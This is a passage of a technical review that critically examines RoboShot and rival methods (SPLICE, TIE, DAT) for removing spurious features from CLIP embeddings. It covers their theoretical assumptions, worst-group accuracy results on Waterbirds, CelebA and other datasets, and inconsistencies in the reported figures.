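*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) takes another route, with assumptions about individual predictions. It splits the embedding space into a semantic part and a shortcut part at right angles to each other. It assumes that an image's semantic part favours the right class by at least $\gamma$ with probability $1 - \zeta$, and that its shortcut part has length at most $B$ (here a length, not the number of neutral concepts). Suppose the difference between two class embeddings also contains a shortcut component of length at most $\varepsilon$.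 That component can change the margin by at most $B\varepsilon$, so the prediction is correct with the same probability whenever

$$\gamma > B\varepsilon .$$

This condition concerns correct answers instead of average weights. But it assumes that the semantic part is good enough to classify most images, and it still requires the two parts to be at right angles.

Even when the edit reliably reduces the spurious weight, it doesn't raise accuracy for every group, as the landbird example showed. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found the same on Waterbirds, where RoboShot improved results for images with a misleading background but worsened them for the others.

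### Errors that don't average out

The most restrictive assumption may be that the noise has a mean of zero. Text about water often mentions waterbirds, so a direction for water may consistently lean towards "waterbird", but under the noise model, a lean towards "landbird" is equally likely.

Suppose the direction is $v = z_{\text{water}} - 0.3\, z_{\text{landbird}}$, which leans away from "landbird". Take two images with a landbird weight of 0.3, one with a water weight of 0.7 and the other with a land background of the same strength. Removing $v$ raises the landbird weight to 0.47 in the water image and lowers it to 0.08 in the land image. If $v$ leaned towards "landbird" instead, the two results would swap. For either image, the average over the two leans is 0.275, close to the original 0.3, so the theory predicts little change. In practice the lean is the same for every image, so removing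 this $v$ erases almost three quarters of the evidence about the bird from images of landbirds over land.

Adila and colleagues also suspected this kind of overlap in ALIGN, and the theory behind TIE explicitly allows for it. The same problem arises if concepts need not be at right angles. One can always describe overlapping concepts using vectors at right angles, but a direction aimed at one concept then has a predictable component along another.

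The edit in the theorems amplifies the original embedding instead of what removal has left, so it preserves more of the useful component than RoboShot does when useful and spurious directions overlap. For an embedding along a useful direction 30° from a spurious one, RoboShot leaves the useful component at half its starting strength, as calculated earlier, while the edit in the theorems would leave it at 1.25 times its starting strength.

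The noise model also gives every off-target concept the same variance. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* describes CLIP's embeddings as ellipsoids, with common, spuriously correlated images near the centre and rare ones in sparser regions. If errors in the directions are similarly uneven, a single $\sigma$ will understate the damage to some concepts and overstate the damage to others.

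#### Removing one direction while preserving another

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, deal directly with overlap. Their method, SPLICE, represents a concept by the covariance between the embeddings and its labels. Let $\Sigma_{x,z}$ be the covariance with the unwanted concept and $\Sigma_{x,y}$ the covariance with the task. SPLICE finds the projection $P$ that changes the embeddings least while satisfying

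$$P\,\Sigma_{x,z} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{x,y} = \Sigma_{x,y} .$$

After this projection, no linear classifier can predict the unwanted concept, while the covariance with the task stays exactly the same.

A simplified version with one spurious direction $v$ and one useful direction $u$ shows how this is possible. Ordinary removal subtracts a multiple of $v$ that depends on $x^\top v$, so it also changes an embedding that lies along $u$. An oblique projection instead uses the part of $v$ at right angles to $u$, called $w$:

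$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{x^\top w}{v^\top w}\, v .$$

This projection maps an embedding along $v$ to zero and leaves one along $u$ unchanged because $u^\top w = 0$. Ordinary removal would leave only a quarter of the component along $u$ when $u$ and $v$ are 30° apart.

However, the projection can magnify other parts of the embedding, by up to a factor of 2 when the two directions are 30° apart and almost 6 when they are 10° apart. The projection is impossible when the directions coincide. SPLICE has a similar condition and needs labels for both the unwanted concept and the task. The simplified formula could use text-derived directions instead, but the guarantee about covariances would no longer hold.

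Holstege and colleagues also show when the choice between ordinary and oblique projection matters. If someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited embeddings without regularisation, all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. A zero-shot classifier isn't retrained, so the choice can change its accuracy.

### Rescaling and partial removal

The theorems leave out rescaling, but this matters little because rescaling doesn't change RoboShot's predictions. Rescaling does matter for a guarantee about cosine similarity. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee by keeping every edited embedding at length one.

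They split an embedding $e$ of length one into a part $e_\parallel$ within the space of the unwanted attribute and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, with lengths $p$ and $q$. The edited embedding is

$$\hat{e} = \alpha\, \frac{e_\parallel}{p} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, \frac{e_\perp}{q}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le p .$$

Setting $\alpha = p$ leaves the embedding unchanged, and $\alpha = 0$ removes the attribute completely. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the edited and original embeddings. The formula that Lian and colleagues derive for $\alpha$ makes the remaining attribute and the loss the same fraction of their largest possible values:

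$$\frac{\alpha}{p} = \frac{1 - \alpha p - \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; q}{1 - q} .$$

For an attribute component of 0.30, this gives $\alpha \approx 0.12$, so about 39% of the component remains. The edited embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, compared with 0.95 after complete removal.

If the losses for an image and a text are $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$, the similarity between them changes by at most $\sqrt{2\ell_I} + \sqrt{2\ell_T}$. In this example, where both embeddings have the same attribute component, that limit is about 0.38. Matching images and texts in the earlier test with colours and a square had similarities of only 0.21 to 0.25, so the limit is much too loose to ensure that an image keeps its class. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't directly guarantee task performance.

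The experiments by Lian and colleagues are more encouraging than the bound. On CelebA with CLIP ViT-L/14, their method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 56.5, compared with 52.3 for RoboShot and 54.0 for the unedited model. Their method reduced the average gap between gender-and-age groups, measured on the class where it was larger, from 45.0 points to 40.1, and RoboShot reduced it to 40.0. Partial removal may explain the better F1 score, but the methods also use different directions, and theirs edits the text embeddings as well as the images.

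## Measured effects on robustness and accuracy in image classification

Adila and colleagues tested RoboShot on all five image datasets without training any model. They used ALIGN, AltCLIP and two sizes of CLIP on the first four. For the chest X-rays, they used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on biomedical images and articles. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after the full edit, and the change in worst-group accuracy in percentage points.

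| Dataset | Model | Average, before | Average, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7 | 82.0 or 83.0 | 27.9 | 54.4 | +26.5 |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.7 | 79.9 | 27.3 | 45.2 | +17.9 |
| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 72.0 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 41.0 | −9.3 |
| Waterbirds | AltCLIP | 90.1 | 78.5 | 35.8 | 54.8 | +19.0 |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 72.7 | 80.5 | +7.8 |
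| CelebA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.6 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 82.6 | +8.3 |
| CelebA | ALIGN | 81.8 | 86.3 | 77.2 | 83.4 | +6.2 |
| CelebA | AltCLIP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 79.7 | 77.2 | −2.5 |
| PACS | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 82.1 | 86.3 | +4.2 |
| PACS | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 79.8 | 83.9 | +4.1 |
| PACS | ALIGN | 95.8 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 73.8 | −3.3 |
| PACS | AltCLIP | 98.5 | 98.7 | 82.6 | 89.5 | +6.9 |
| VLCS | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 20.5 | 33.0 | +12.5 |
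| VLCS | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 4.2 | 12.6 | +8.4 |
| VLCS | ALIGN | 78.8 | 77.6 | 33.0 | 39.8 | +6.8 |
| VLCS | AltCLIP | 78.3 | 78.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 | +0.3 |
| CXR14 | BiomedCLIP | 55.3 | 56.2 | 28.9 | 41.6 | +12.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 17 cases and fell in three. The mean change was +7.4 points and the median +6.9. The gains varied widely by model. Over the first four datasets, they averaged 12.8 points for ViT-B/32, 9.7 for ViT-L/14, 5.9 for AltCLIP and 0.1 for ALIGN.

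The worst group can change after the edit. If worst-group accuracy rises, the original worst group must have improved by at least that much, since every group is now at or above the new minimum. If it falls, another group may have dropped below the original one. The 14 gains are therefore minimum gains for the groups that started out worst, but in the three cases with losses, those groups may not have lost accuracy.

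### The headline figure of 15.98%

The abstract reports an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy across nine image and text datasets, "with trivial decrease in overall accuracy over several zero-shot baselines". This figure is more than twice the mean gain in the image table, and the paper doesn't show how it was calculated. Several obvious calculations give other results:

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Mean gain in points |
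|---|---|---|
| Images, against the unedited models | 17 | 7.4 |
| Images and texts, against the unedited models | 25 | 6.4 |
| Images, against prompts that name the spurious attribute | 12 | 12.8 |
| Images and texts, against every baseline in the two main tables | 45 | 8.5 |

The 15.98% figure doesn't match a relative gain either. Mean worst-group accuracy on images rose from 51.7% to 59.1%, a relative gain of 14.4%. Averaging the 17 relative gains gives 33%, largely because the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on VLCS tripled from 4.2% to 12.6%. A relative gain can't be calculated for all the text results, because one of the unedited text classifiers started at zero.

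The 15.98% figure also appears in the September 2023 version of the paper. It may come from selected baselines or from earlier results no longer in the tables. For images, readers can check only the 7.4-point figure.

### The loss of average accuracy

Average accuracy rose in ten cases, stayed the same in one and fell in six, for a mean loss of about 1.4 points. This loss is small because large gains on CelebA offset large losses on Waterbirds. All four models gained 3.7 to 4.9 points on CelebA, while on Waterbirds ViT-L/14 lost 8.8 points, AltCLIP 11.6 and ALIGN 21.1. In nine other cases, the average moved by 1.5 points or less.

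The exception on Waterbirds is ViT-B/32, whose average accuracy rose to 82.0% according to the paper's main table, or 83.0% according to its ablation. The main table's gap of 28.6 points between average and worst-group accuracy fits 83.0%, not 82.0%. The lower value may be a copying error, since 82.0% is also the ablation's result for removal alone.

These averages look worse when compared with a classifier that answers "landbird" for every image. The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images, and Adila and colleagues list 642 in the worst group. Each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so there must be 1,284 waterbirds and 4,510 landbirds, and the constant answer would be right for 77.8% of the images. After the edit, ViT-L/14 and AltCLIP beat that by only 2.1 and 0.7 points, and ALIGN fell far short at 50.9%, which is poor for a task with two classes. The constant answer is still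 useless in practice because its worst-group accuracy is zero.

The number of errors can also be calculated from the group sizes, assuming that average accuracy is the share of all test images classified correctly. For the three models whose worst-group accuracy rose, the worst group before editing must have been one of the two waterbird groups, presumably waterbirds on land. Each landbird group has 2,255 images, so accuracy that low in either one would have produced more errors than the model made in total. The counts below can be off by a few images because the percentages are rounded.

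| Model | All errors, before | All errors, after | Fewer errors in the original worst group (at least) | More errors in the other groups (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1,118 | 985 | 170 | 37 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 655 | 1,165 | 115 | 625 |
| AltCLIP | 574 | 1,246 | 122 | 794 |

For ViT-B/32, the gain in worst-group accuracy outweighed the loss elsewhere. The other two models made five to seven additional errors outside the worst group for every corrected worst-group error that can be confirmed from the figures. That loss of accuracy isn't trivial, and whether it is acceptable depends on the application.

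The error counts also raise doubt about what the edit corrected. Unedited ViT-L/14 made about 467 of its 655 errors in the worst group, which leaves 188 for the other three. Even if all 188 were landbirds over water, the model classified almost 92% of that group correctly. It therefore often mistook waterbirds for landbirds but rarely did the opposite. Adding a small bonus to every image's "waterbird" score would also improve such a model's worst-group accuracy, without using any information about backgrounds. Comparing RoboShot with such a bonus would show how much of the gain came from removing the background.

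### Why removal lowers accuracy

The margin analysis by Adila and colleagues helps explain these losses. Removal raises the margins of images that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, and lowers the margins of images that follow it. Before removal, the images that break it also tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, so they produce more errors. How many predictions change depends on how many images of each kind lie near the boundary.

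According to the paper, the gain outweighs the loss "in most cases", with ALIGN as the counterexample. This is true across all the datasets together, but on Waterbirds the loss was larger for three of the four models. The paper also says that removal improves results for the images that break the correlation, even when the average falls. This could be true even though ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 8.7 points after removal alone. Landbirds over water outnumber waterbirds on land by more than three to one, so a gain for those landbirds could outweigh a loss for those waterbirds when the two groups are combined.

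The Waterbirds test set is also unusually favourable to removal, because half of its images break the correlation. Suppose an edit raises accuracy on those images from 70% to 85% and lowers it on the rest from 95% to 88%. Average accuracy on a balanced test set rises from 82.5% to 86.5%. If 95% of images follow the correlation, as in the Waterbirds training set, the same edit lowers the average from 93.8% to 87.9%. Removal is therefore likely to produce a larger loss, or a smaller gain, on ordinary photographs than on a balanced test set.

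#### Khani and Liang's third explanation

Researchers had already offered two reasons why removing spurious features can lower accuracy. First, the features that define the class may be too noisy or incomplete, as in a blurred photograph of a bird, so that even the best possible classifier needs the spurious ones. Second, the removal may damage the useful features, as can happen when RoboShot removes impure directions.

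Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even without either problem. They study linear regression with fewer training examples than features. The useful features $z$ determine the target exactly, and the spurious feature $s$ is a weighted sum of them, so it adds no information. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

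Their small example has three useful features:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3 .$$

The only training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. A model without $s$ must put a weight of 2 on $z_1$, for a sum of squares of 4. A model with $s$ can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, for a sum of 2, so training prefers that solution. Replacing $s$ by its definition shows what each model assumes about the features it never saw vary:

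| | Weight on $z_1$ | Weight on $z_2$ | Weight on $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model without $s$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with $s$ | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Removing $s$ raises the squared error from 0 to 4 for a test example with $z = (0, 1, 0)$ and lowers it from 16 to 4 for one with $z = (0, 0, 1)$. Removal therefore hurts one group and helps the other, even though the spurious feature has the same definition for both. (The paper and a Stanford AI Lab blog post about it reverse these two effects, but the weights they give imply the version here.) If $z_2$ and $z_3$ are uncorrelated with mean zero, removal lowers the average error whenever the variance of $z_3$ is more than a third of the variance of $z_2$.

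Khani and Liang prove that, outside special cases, no condition on the true weights alone can guarantee that removing a spurious feature helps. A balanced dataset in which the spurious feature and the target are independent can't guarantee it either. Whether removal helps also depends on which directions the training data covers and how the test examples vary in the directions it doesn't cover.

Similar effects appeared in trained neural networks. In one experiment, a network with 128 hidden units predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick from a CelebA photograph and a variable indicating whether the person wore earrings. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, removing the variable lowered overall accuracy by 1 point, from about 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings and for people who wore neither. It rose for people who wore only one, including those with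 earrings but no lipstick, for whom the network had been right only 33% of the time. Across the paper's experiments, accuracy rose by up to 30% in some groups and fell by 7% in others.

This third explanation doesn't apply directly to RoboShot. Khani and Liang train a new model without the spurious feature, and the loss in accuracy comes from assumptions made in that training about unseen directions. RoboShot edits embeddings from a model that is already trained, so it introduces no new assumptions. The two older explanations are more relevant to it. A classifier may need the background when the bird is small or partly hidden, and removing an impure direction erases some evidence about the bird.

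Khani and Liang show that removing one spurious feature makes a model more sensitive to the remaining ones. On CelebA, removing hair colour made the lipstick classifier less robust to earrings. They retrained the model, but an edit without retraining can have a similar effect. Suppose the bird contributes 0.10 to an image's margin, the background 0.30, and a spurious concept that the language model didn't list −0.20. The margin is 0.20, so the classifier is right. If only the background is removed, the unlisted concept outweighs the bird, and the margin falls to −0.10, making the classifier wrong.

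### Prompts that name the background

A simpler approach is to describe the spurious attribute in the class texts. On Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues used four texts, such as "waterbird with water background" and "waterbird with land background", as a baseline called group prompting. Someone has to know the attribute to write them, so there are no results for VLCS and CXR14. Worst-group accuracies (%) on the other three datasets were:

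| Dataset | Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unedited | 27.9 | 27.3 | 50.3 | 35.8 |
| Waterbirds | Group prompts | 43.5 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 29.4 |
| Waterbirds | RoboShot | 54.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | Unedited | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Group prompts | 74.9 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| CelebA | RoboShot | 80.5 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 77.2 |
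| PACS | Unedited | 82.1 | 79.8 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| PACS | Group prompts | 82.7 | 86.6 | 65.0 | 85.4 |
| PACS | RoboShot | 86.3 | 83.9 | 73.8 | 89.5 |

RoboShot did better than group prompting in ten of the 12 comparisons, even though it used less information. But group prompting is a weak baseline, because it did worse than the unedited model in seven of the 12 cases and lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points on average.

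The additive picture of embeddings suggests why naming the background wouldn't help. Suppose the text embedding for class $j$ with background $b$ is simply $c^j + w^b$, and the prediction is the class of the best-matching text. The best score for class $j$ is then

$$\max_b \; x^\top (c^j + w^b) = x^\top c^j + \max_b \; x^\top w^b .$$

The last term is the same for both classes, so the prediction doesn't change, and any background already present in $c^j$ stays there. In practice, predictions do change because embeddings aren't exactly additive and CLIP scales them to length one, but nothing in the method makes those changes likely to be improvements. Results can get much worse, as when ALIGN fell from 50.3% to 5.8% on Waterbirds.

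Group prompting therefore doesn't show how well one could do by knowing the spurious attribute. A better test would be to remove a direction built from the known attribute, as Chuang and colleagues do.

### How reliable the numbers are

RoboShot's results have no error bars. Adila and colleagues note that these experiments involve no randomness, since the models are frozen and nothing is trained. But different answers from ChatGPT would give different directions, and a different sample of test images would give different accuracies. For an accuracy near 50% measured on 642 images, the standard error from sampling the images is about 2 points. The large changes on Waterbirds are well outside that range.

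#### Very small groups

The other datasets have smaller groups. The paper's figure of 20 images for the worst group in VLCS is inconsistent with the reported scores, because accuracy on 20 images must be a multiple of 5%. ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.5% to 33.0%, and ALIGN's from 33.0% to 39.8%. These scores fit a group of 88 images, with 18, 29 and 35 classified correctly. In total, ten different worst-group scores from the paper's VLCS experiments with these two models fit that size. If the group does have 88 images, ViT-B/32's gain of 12.5 points is a net increase of 11 correctly classified images, and ALIGN's gain of 6.8 points is a net increase of six. The standard error of each accuracy would be about 5 points.

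A group of 88 images is too small to be one of the four source datasets in VLCS, which together have 10,725 images, unless one source contributed very few. It could easily be a single class from one source. PACS has the same problem, since the paper lists four styles as its groups but gives only 80 images for the worst one, out of 9,991 in the dataset. If each group is instead one class from one style or source, PACS has 28 groups and VLCS has 20.

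With many small groups, the lowest score tends to come from a group that did badly partly by chance, and a few images can change which group that is. On PACS, ViT-B/32's score of 86.3% after the edit fits 69 correct answers out of 80, but its earlier score of 82.1% is impossible for 80 images, so the two scores probably describe different groups. A gain may also have little to do with style or source. If the worst group was one class in one style, amplifying the features of that class could help without making the model less sensitive to style.

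The CXR14 result is even harder to interpret because the two groups are the classes themselves. Accuracy on the harder class rose by at least 12.7 points, but average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. If the classes are equally common, accuracy on the other class must have fallen by at least 10.9 points, so RoboShot mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, as changing the decision threshold would. Accuracy on the other class could have stayed the same or risen only if the harder class made up no more than about 7% of the images.

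#### The wording of the class texts

The main Waterbirds experiment used "a landbird" and "a waterbird" as class texts. Adila and colleagues used the bare class names when they tested averaged phrases, and with those names unedited ViT-B/32 scored 5.9 points higher on average and 1.7 points higher in the worst group. If the wording is the only difference, dropping the article raised average accuracy by more than the 2.3 points RoboShot added, so the only gain in average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on starting from the weaker texts.

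The worst-group gain is much larger than this effect. For ViT-L/14, however, Chuang and colleagues' unedited model reached 45.3% on Waterbirds, about the same as RoboShot's 45.2% after the edit. A fair test would edit the embeddings with several reasonable wordings and report the range. Choosing the best wording from test results would use labels, so the method would no longer be label-free.

#### Pasted backgrounds

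Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the background is, usefully, known and independent of the bird. That independence also makes the images unlike real photographs. When a duck sits on a real lake, the water hides its feet and shows its reflection, so the background affects what is visible of the bird. The pasted images suit a method that treats bird and background as separate parts of an embedding. Removing the background part might do more damage in natural photographs, where the two are harder to separate. None of RoboShot's five image datasets tests this with a known background attribute. *Debiasing CLIP* also tests for background bias on CounterAnimal, which has many classes and separate easy and hard subsets.

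#### Is unedited CLIP biased on CelebA?

RoboShot's best results are on CelebA, with clear gains in average accuracy for all four models and in worst-group accuracy for three. But researchers disagree about whether zero-shot CLIP has a gender bias to correct on this dataset. *Debiasing CLIP* leaves CelebA out because it found no significant bias in the unedited model, and it cites earlier work in support. It tests gender bias on generated images of people in different occupations instead.

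RoboShot's baselines partly support that decision. In the unedited models, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was only 2.6 to 7.4 points on CelebA, compared with 21.7 to 61.4 on Waterbirds. Some evidence of bias remains, since Chuang and colleagues found that CLIP's text embedding for blond hair was closer to "female" than to "male". However, an association in the class texts can exist without causing many errors.

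The scores also suggest that the CelebA gains weren't mainly on blond men, the rare group that makes the dataset a standard test. That group has 180 test images, and none of the worst-group scores for the two CLIP models, before or after the edit, is a correctly rounded accuracy on 180 images. For example, ViT-L/14 scored 74.3% before the edit, but the nearest possible accuracies are 73.9% and 74.4%. The models' worst group was probably a larger one, possibly women without blond hair, who also break the correlation. In that case, the edit could still have reduced a gender bias. But the class texts also fit grey and red hair poorly, which would lower accuracy in that group for a reason unrelated to gender.

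A larger worst group would explain why average accuracy rose along with worst-group accuracy for the two CLIP models. It may also explain why AltCLIP's average rose by 3.7 points while its worst-group accuracy fell. AltCLIP's worst-group score of 79.7% before the edit isn't possible for the 180 images of blond men, but its score of 77.2% after the edit is. The edit may have helped the larger groups and made blond men the new worst group, which would mean it introduced the disparity that CelebA is supposed to measure.

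## Other ways to edit the embedding

RoboShot's removal step deletes an image embedding's entire component along a concept direction, including any evidence about the class. Other methods shift the embedding by a fixed amount, learn a projection, change the class texts or use labels to preserve evidence about the class. Many reach higher worst-group accuracy than RoboShot on Waterbirds, but most require someone to name the spurious attribute or label some images.

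### TIE: a shift in place of removal

TIE, by Lu and colleagues, starts from one text for each value of the spurious attribute, such as "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background". Let $v_a$ be the embedding of the text for value $a$, scaled to length one. TIE computes the average component along $v_a$ for images with that background, then subtracts this amount from each of them:

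$$\lambda_a = \mathbb{E}\big[x^\top v_a \mid a\big], \qquad x \leftarrow x - \lambda_a v_a .$$

All images with a water background therefore move by the same vector, regardless of how much water they show, whereas removal would subtract a different amount from each.

TIE needs to know the background of every test image. A variant called TIE\* has CLIP guess it, using the same zero-shot rule that it uses for classes:

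$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; x^\top v_a .$$

TIE\* needs no labels, but a person has to name the attribute and write a text for each of its values. Both versions also need a collection of images to compute the averages. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* reports that TIE's public code uses the training images of the target dataset. RoboShot can edit an image without using others.

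#### A separate threshold for each background

The effect of the shift on a class score is easy to calculate:

$$(x - \lambda_a v_a)^\top c^j = x^\top c^j - \lambda_a\, v_a^\top c^j .$$

The last term is the same for every image with background $a$, so TIE in effect adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each class, depending on the background. The text similarities that Chuang and colleagues measured indicate the rough size of this adjustment. Their text for "water" was 0.04 closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird", and their text for "land" was 0.10 closer to "landbird". If images have an average similarity of 0.22 to the text for their background, TIE lowers the score of "waterbird" relative to "landbird" by about 0.009 over water and raises it by 0.022 over land.

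TIE can't make CLIP better at telling two birds apart when both are on land, because it keeps their margins in the same order and only moves the threshold between the classes. Even so, when TIE was given the true backgrounds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 78.8%. Much of the model's error on this dataset therefore comes from a badly placed threshold for each background, and CLIP's embedding already contains enough information to classify most of the birds.

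#### When a shift beats removal

Lu and colleagues justify the shift with a simple model in which an embedding has a background feature and a class feature, each equal to 1 or −1 plus normally distributed noise. They prove that the best shift in this model cancels the average background feature.

Their comparison with RoboShot, described earlier, favours TIE unless the concept direction is almost pure. But the comparison relies on a formula for RoboShot's accuracy that can't be right as printed. If the direction is pure, removing it leaves only the class feature. The classifier's weight on that feature, $\beta$, then multiplies the signal and the noise equally, so accuracy shouldn't depend on $\beta$, but in the printed formula it approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows.

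Recalculating from the same model gives a less one-sided result. The table assumes that all noise has variance one, the classifier weights both features equally, and the four groups are equally common. Contamination is the amount of class feature per unit of background feature in the direction. The unedited classifier's worst-group accuracy is 50%.

| Contamination | Removal (%) | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
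| 0 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.2 | 78.4 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| 0.6 | 63.4 | 72.0 |

Removal does better than a shift until contamination reaches about 0.4, because it also removes variation in how strongly images show their background, which adds noise to the decision. A shift leaves that variation in place but is much less sensitive to an impure direction. The better edit therefore depends on how pure the directions are, and nobody has measured the contamination in RoboShot's directions.

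#### The cost of guessing the background

Lu and colleagues compared TIE\* with RoboShot on three versions of CLIP and two datasets. TIE\* had the higher worst-group accuracy in five of the six cases, by 1.3 to 16.4 points. In the sixth, ViT-L/14 on CelebA, RoboShot led by 0.6 points.

The methods may have started from different baselines, though. According to the paper, all methods used the same class texts, but RoboShot's worst-group scores for the two ViT models match those in earlier experiments by Adila and colleagues, who used different texts. Unedited ViT-B/32 scored 41.4% on Waterbirds in the paper's experiments and 27.9% in the earlier ones. Relative to their own baselines, RoboShot gained 26.5 points with this model and TIE\* gained 19.9. With ViT-L/14, RoboShot gained 17.9 points and TIE\* gained 29.7.

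With ViT-L/14, knowing the true spurious attribute put TIE ahead of TIE\* by 17.2 points on Waterbirds but only 2.6 on CelebA. This may be because the model guesses gender more accurately than background. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently measured the same model's accuracy at guessing the spurious attribute in each group. In the worst group, it was right about gender for 97.1% of CelebA images but about the background for only 72.0% of Waterbirds images.

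If CLIP mistakes the land behind a waterbird for water, perhaps because the bird itself suggests water, the image receives the penalty of 0.009 instead of the bonus of 0.022. The image loses the correction and moves further towards the wrong class, even though it belongs to the group that most needs correcting.

Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. They averaged the embeddings of five GPT-4-written phrases for each background, which raised the worst-group accuracy of TIE\* on Waterbirds from 61.2% to 65.0% for ViT-B/32 and from 34.1% to 38.6% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, but made no difference for ViT-L/14. They also trained a small network on 100 to 1,000 labelled images to recognise backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose almost in line with the network's accuracy, and with 1,000 labels it nearly matched that of TIE with the true backgrounds.

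#### RoboShot on other datasets

The same experiments tested RoboShot on datasets that the RoboShot paper didn't use. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, where colour patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. The COVID-19 dataset contains chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, with gender as the spurious attribute. FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes from five world regions. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

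| Dataset | Unedited | RoboShot | TIE\* | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 42.2 | 53.3 | 61.1 | 65.9 |
| COVID-19 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| FMoW | 18.1 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 20.2 |

RoboShot did worse than the unedited model on two of the three datasets. It also lowered the ResNet-50 version's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 35.4% to 26.6%. These tests come from the paper introducing a competing method. They used new ChatGPT answers for datasets that the RoboShot paper didn't cover, so better answers might improve the results. The COVID-19 groups also seem very small, since 44.8% fits 13 correct predictions out of 29. But one might expect the FMoW result if the language model's answers describe differences between kinds of building while the groups are regions.

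### Density-Aware Translation: correcting scores with reference images

Density-Aware Translation (DAT) doesn't move the embedding, despite its name. It changes the similarity scores, using a measure of how typical an image is of each group. For class $y$ and background $a$, let $s_{y,a}$ be the image's similarity to a text such as "a photo of a waterbird in land". The corrected score is

$$\tilde{s}_{y,a} = \frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a} + \varepsilon)^{\lambda}} ,$$

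where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the correction.

The term $D_{y,a}$ divides the image's distance to its $k$-th nearest reference image from the group by the corresponding distance for each of its $k$ neighbours, then averages these ratios. A value near 1 means that the region around the image is as dense as the regions around its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is sparser. A landbird over water may match the text "waterbird in water" well, but it should lie further from real images of that group. DAT also averages each class's corrected scores with the score for the plain class text, and predicts the class with the highest score of either kind.

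DAT needs labeled reference images. On Waterbirds, it uses 56 training images from each of the four groups, because the training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land. Choosing these images requires the average embedding of each group, so every image in the pool needs class and background labels. DAT\* replaces the background labels with CLIP's predictions, as TIE\* does. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* calls this variant label-free, but it still sorts the reference images by their true class.

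With a strong correction, these labelled images largely determine the answer. DAT uses $\lambda = 10$ on Waterbirds, so a density term of 1.1 divides the score by 2.6. Similarities between images and matching texts vary far less, from about 0.21 to 0.25 in the earlier test with colours and a square. At this setting, DAT probably works more like a nearest-neighbour classifier with 224 labelled examples than like a zero-shot method. DAT\* uses $\lambda = 1$ on Waterbirds, and both use 1 on CelebA, which gives the texts much more influence. Worst-group accuracy stayed above TIE's across a wide range of settings for ViT-L/14, but there is no obvious way to choose 10 for one dataset and 1 for another without labels.

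The scores are high, as expected with this much information. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% and DAT\* 79.8%, compared with 45.2% for RoboShot. With ALIGN, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0%, while DAT raised it to 73.4% and DAT\* to 63.7%. But on CelebA with ViT-B/32, both versions of DAT scored 78.5%, slightly below the unedited model and 2 points below RoboShot.

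### Learning a projection

#### RoboShot's label-free adaptation

Label-free adaptation (LFA) replaces RoboShot's fixed edit with a matrix $\Pi$ that multiplies every image embedding. Adila and colleagues start from the matrix that best reproduces RoboShot's own edit on a set of unlabelled training images. They then adjust it to reduce this loss, averaged over those images:

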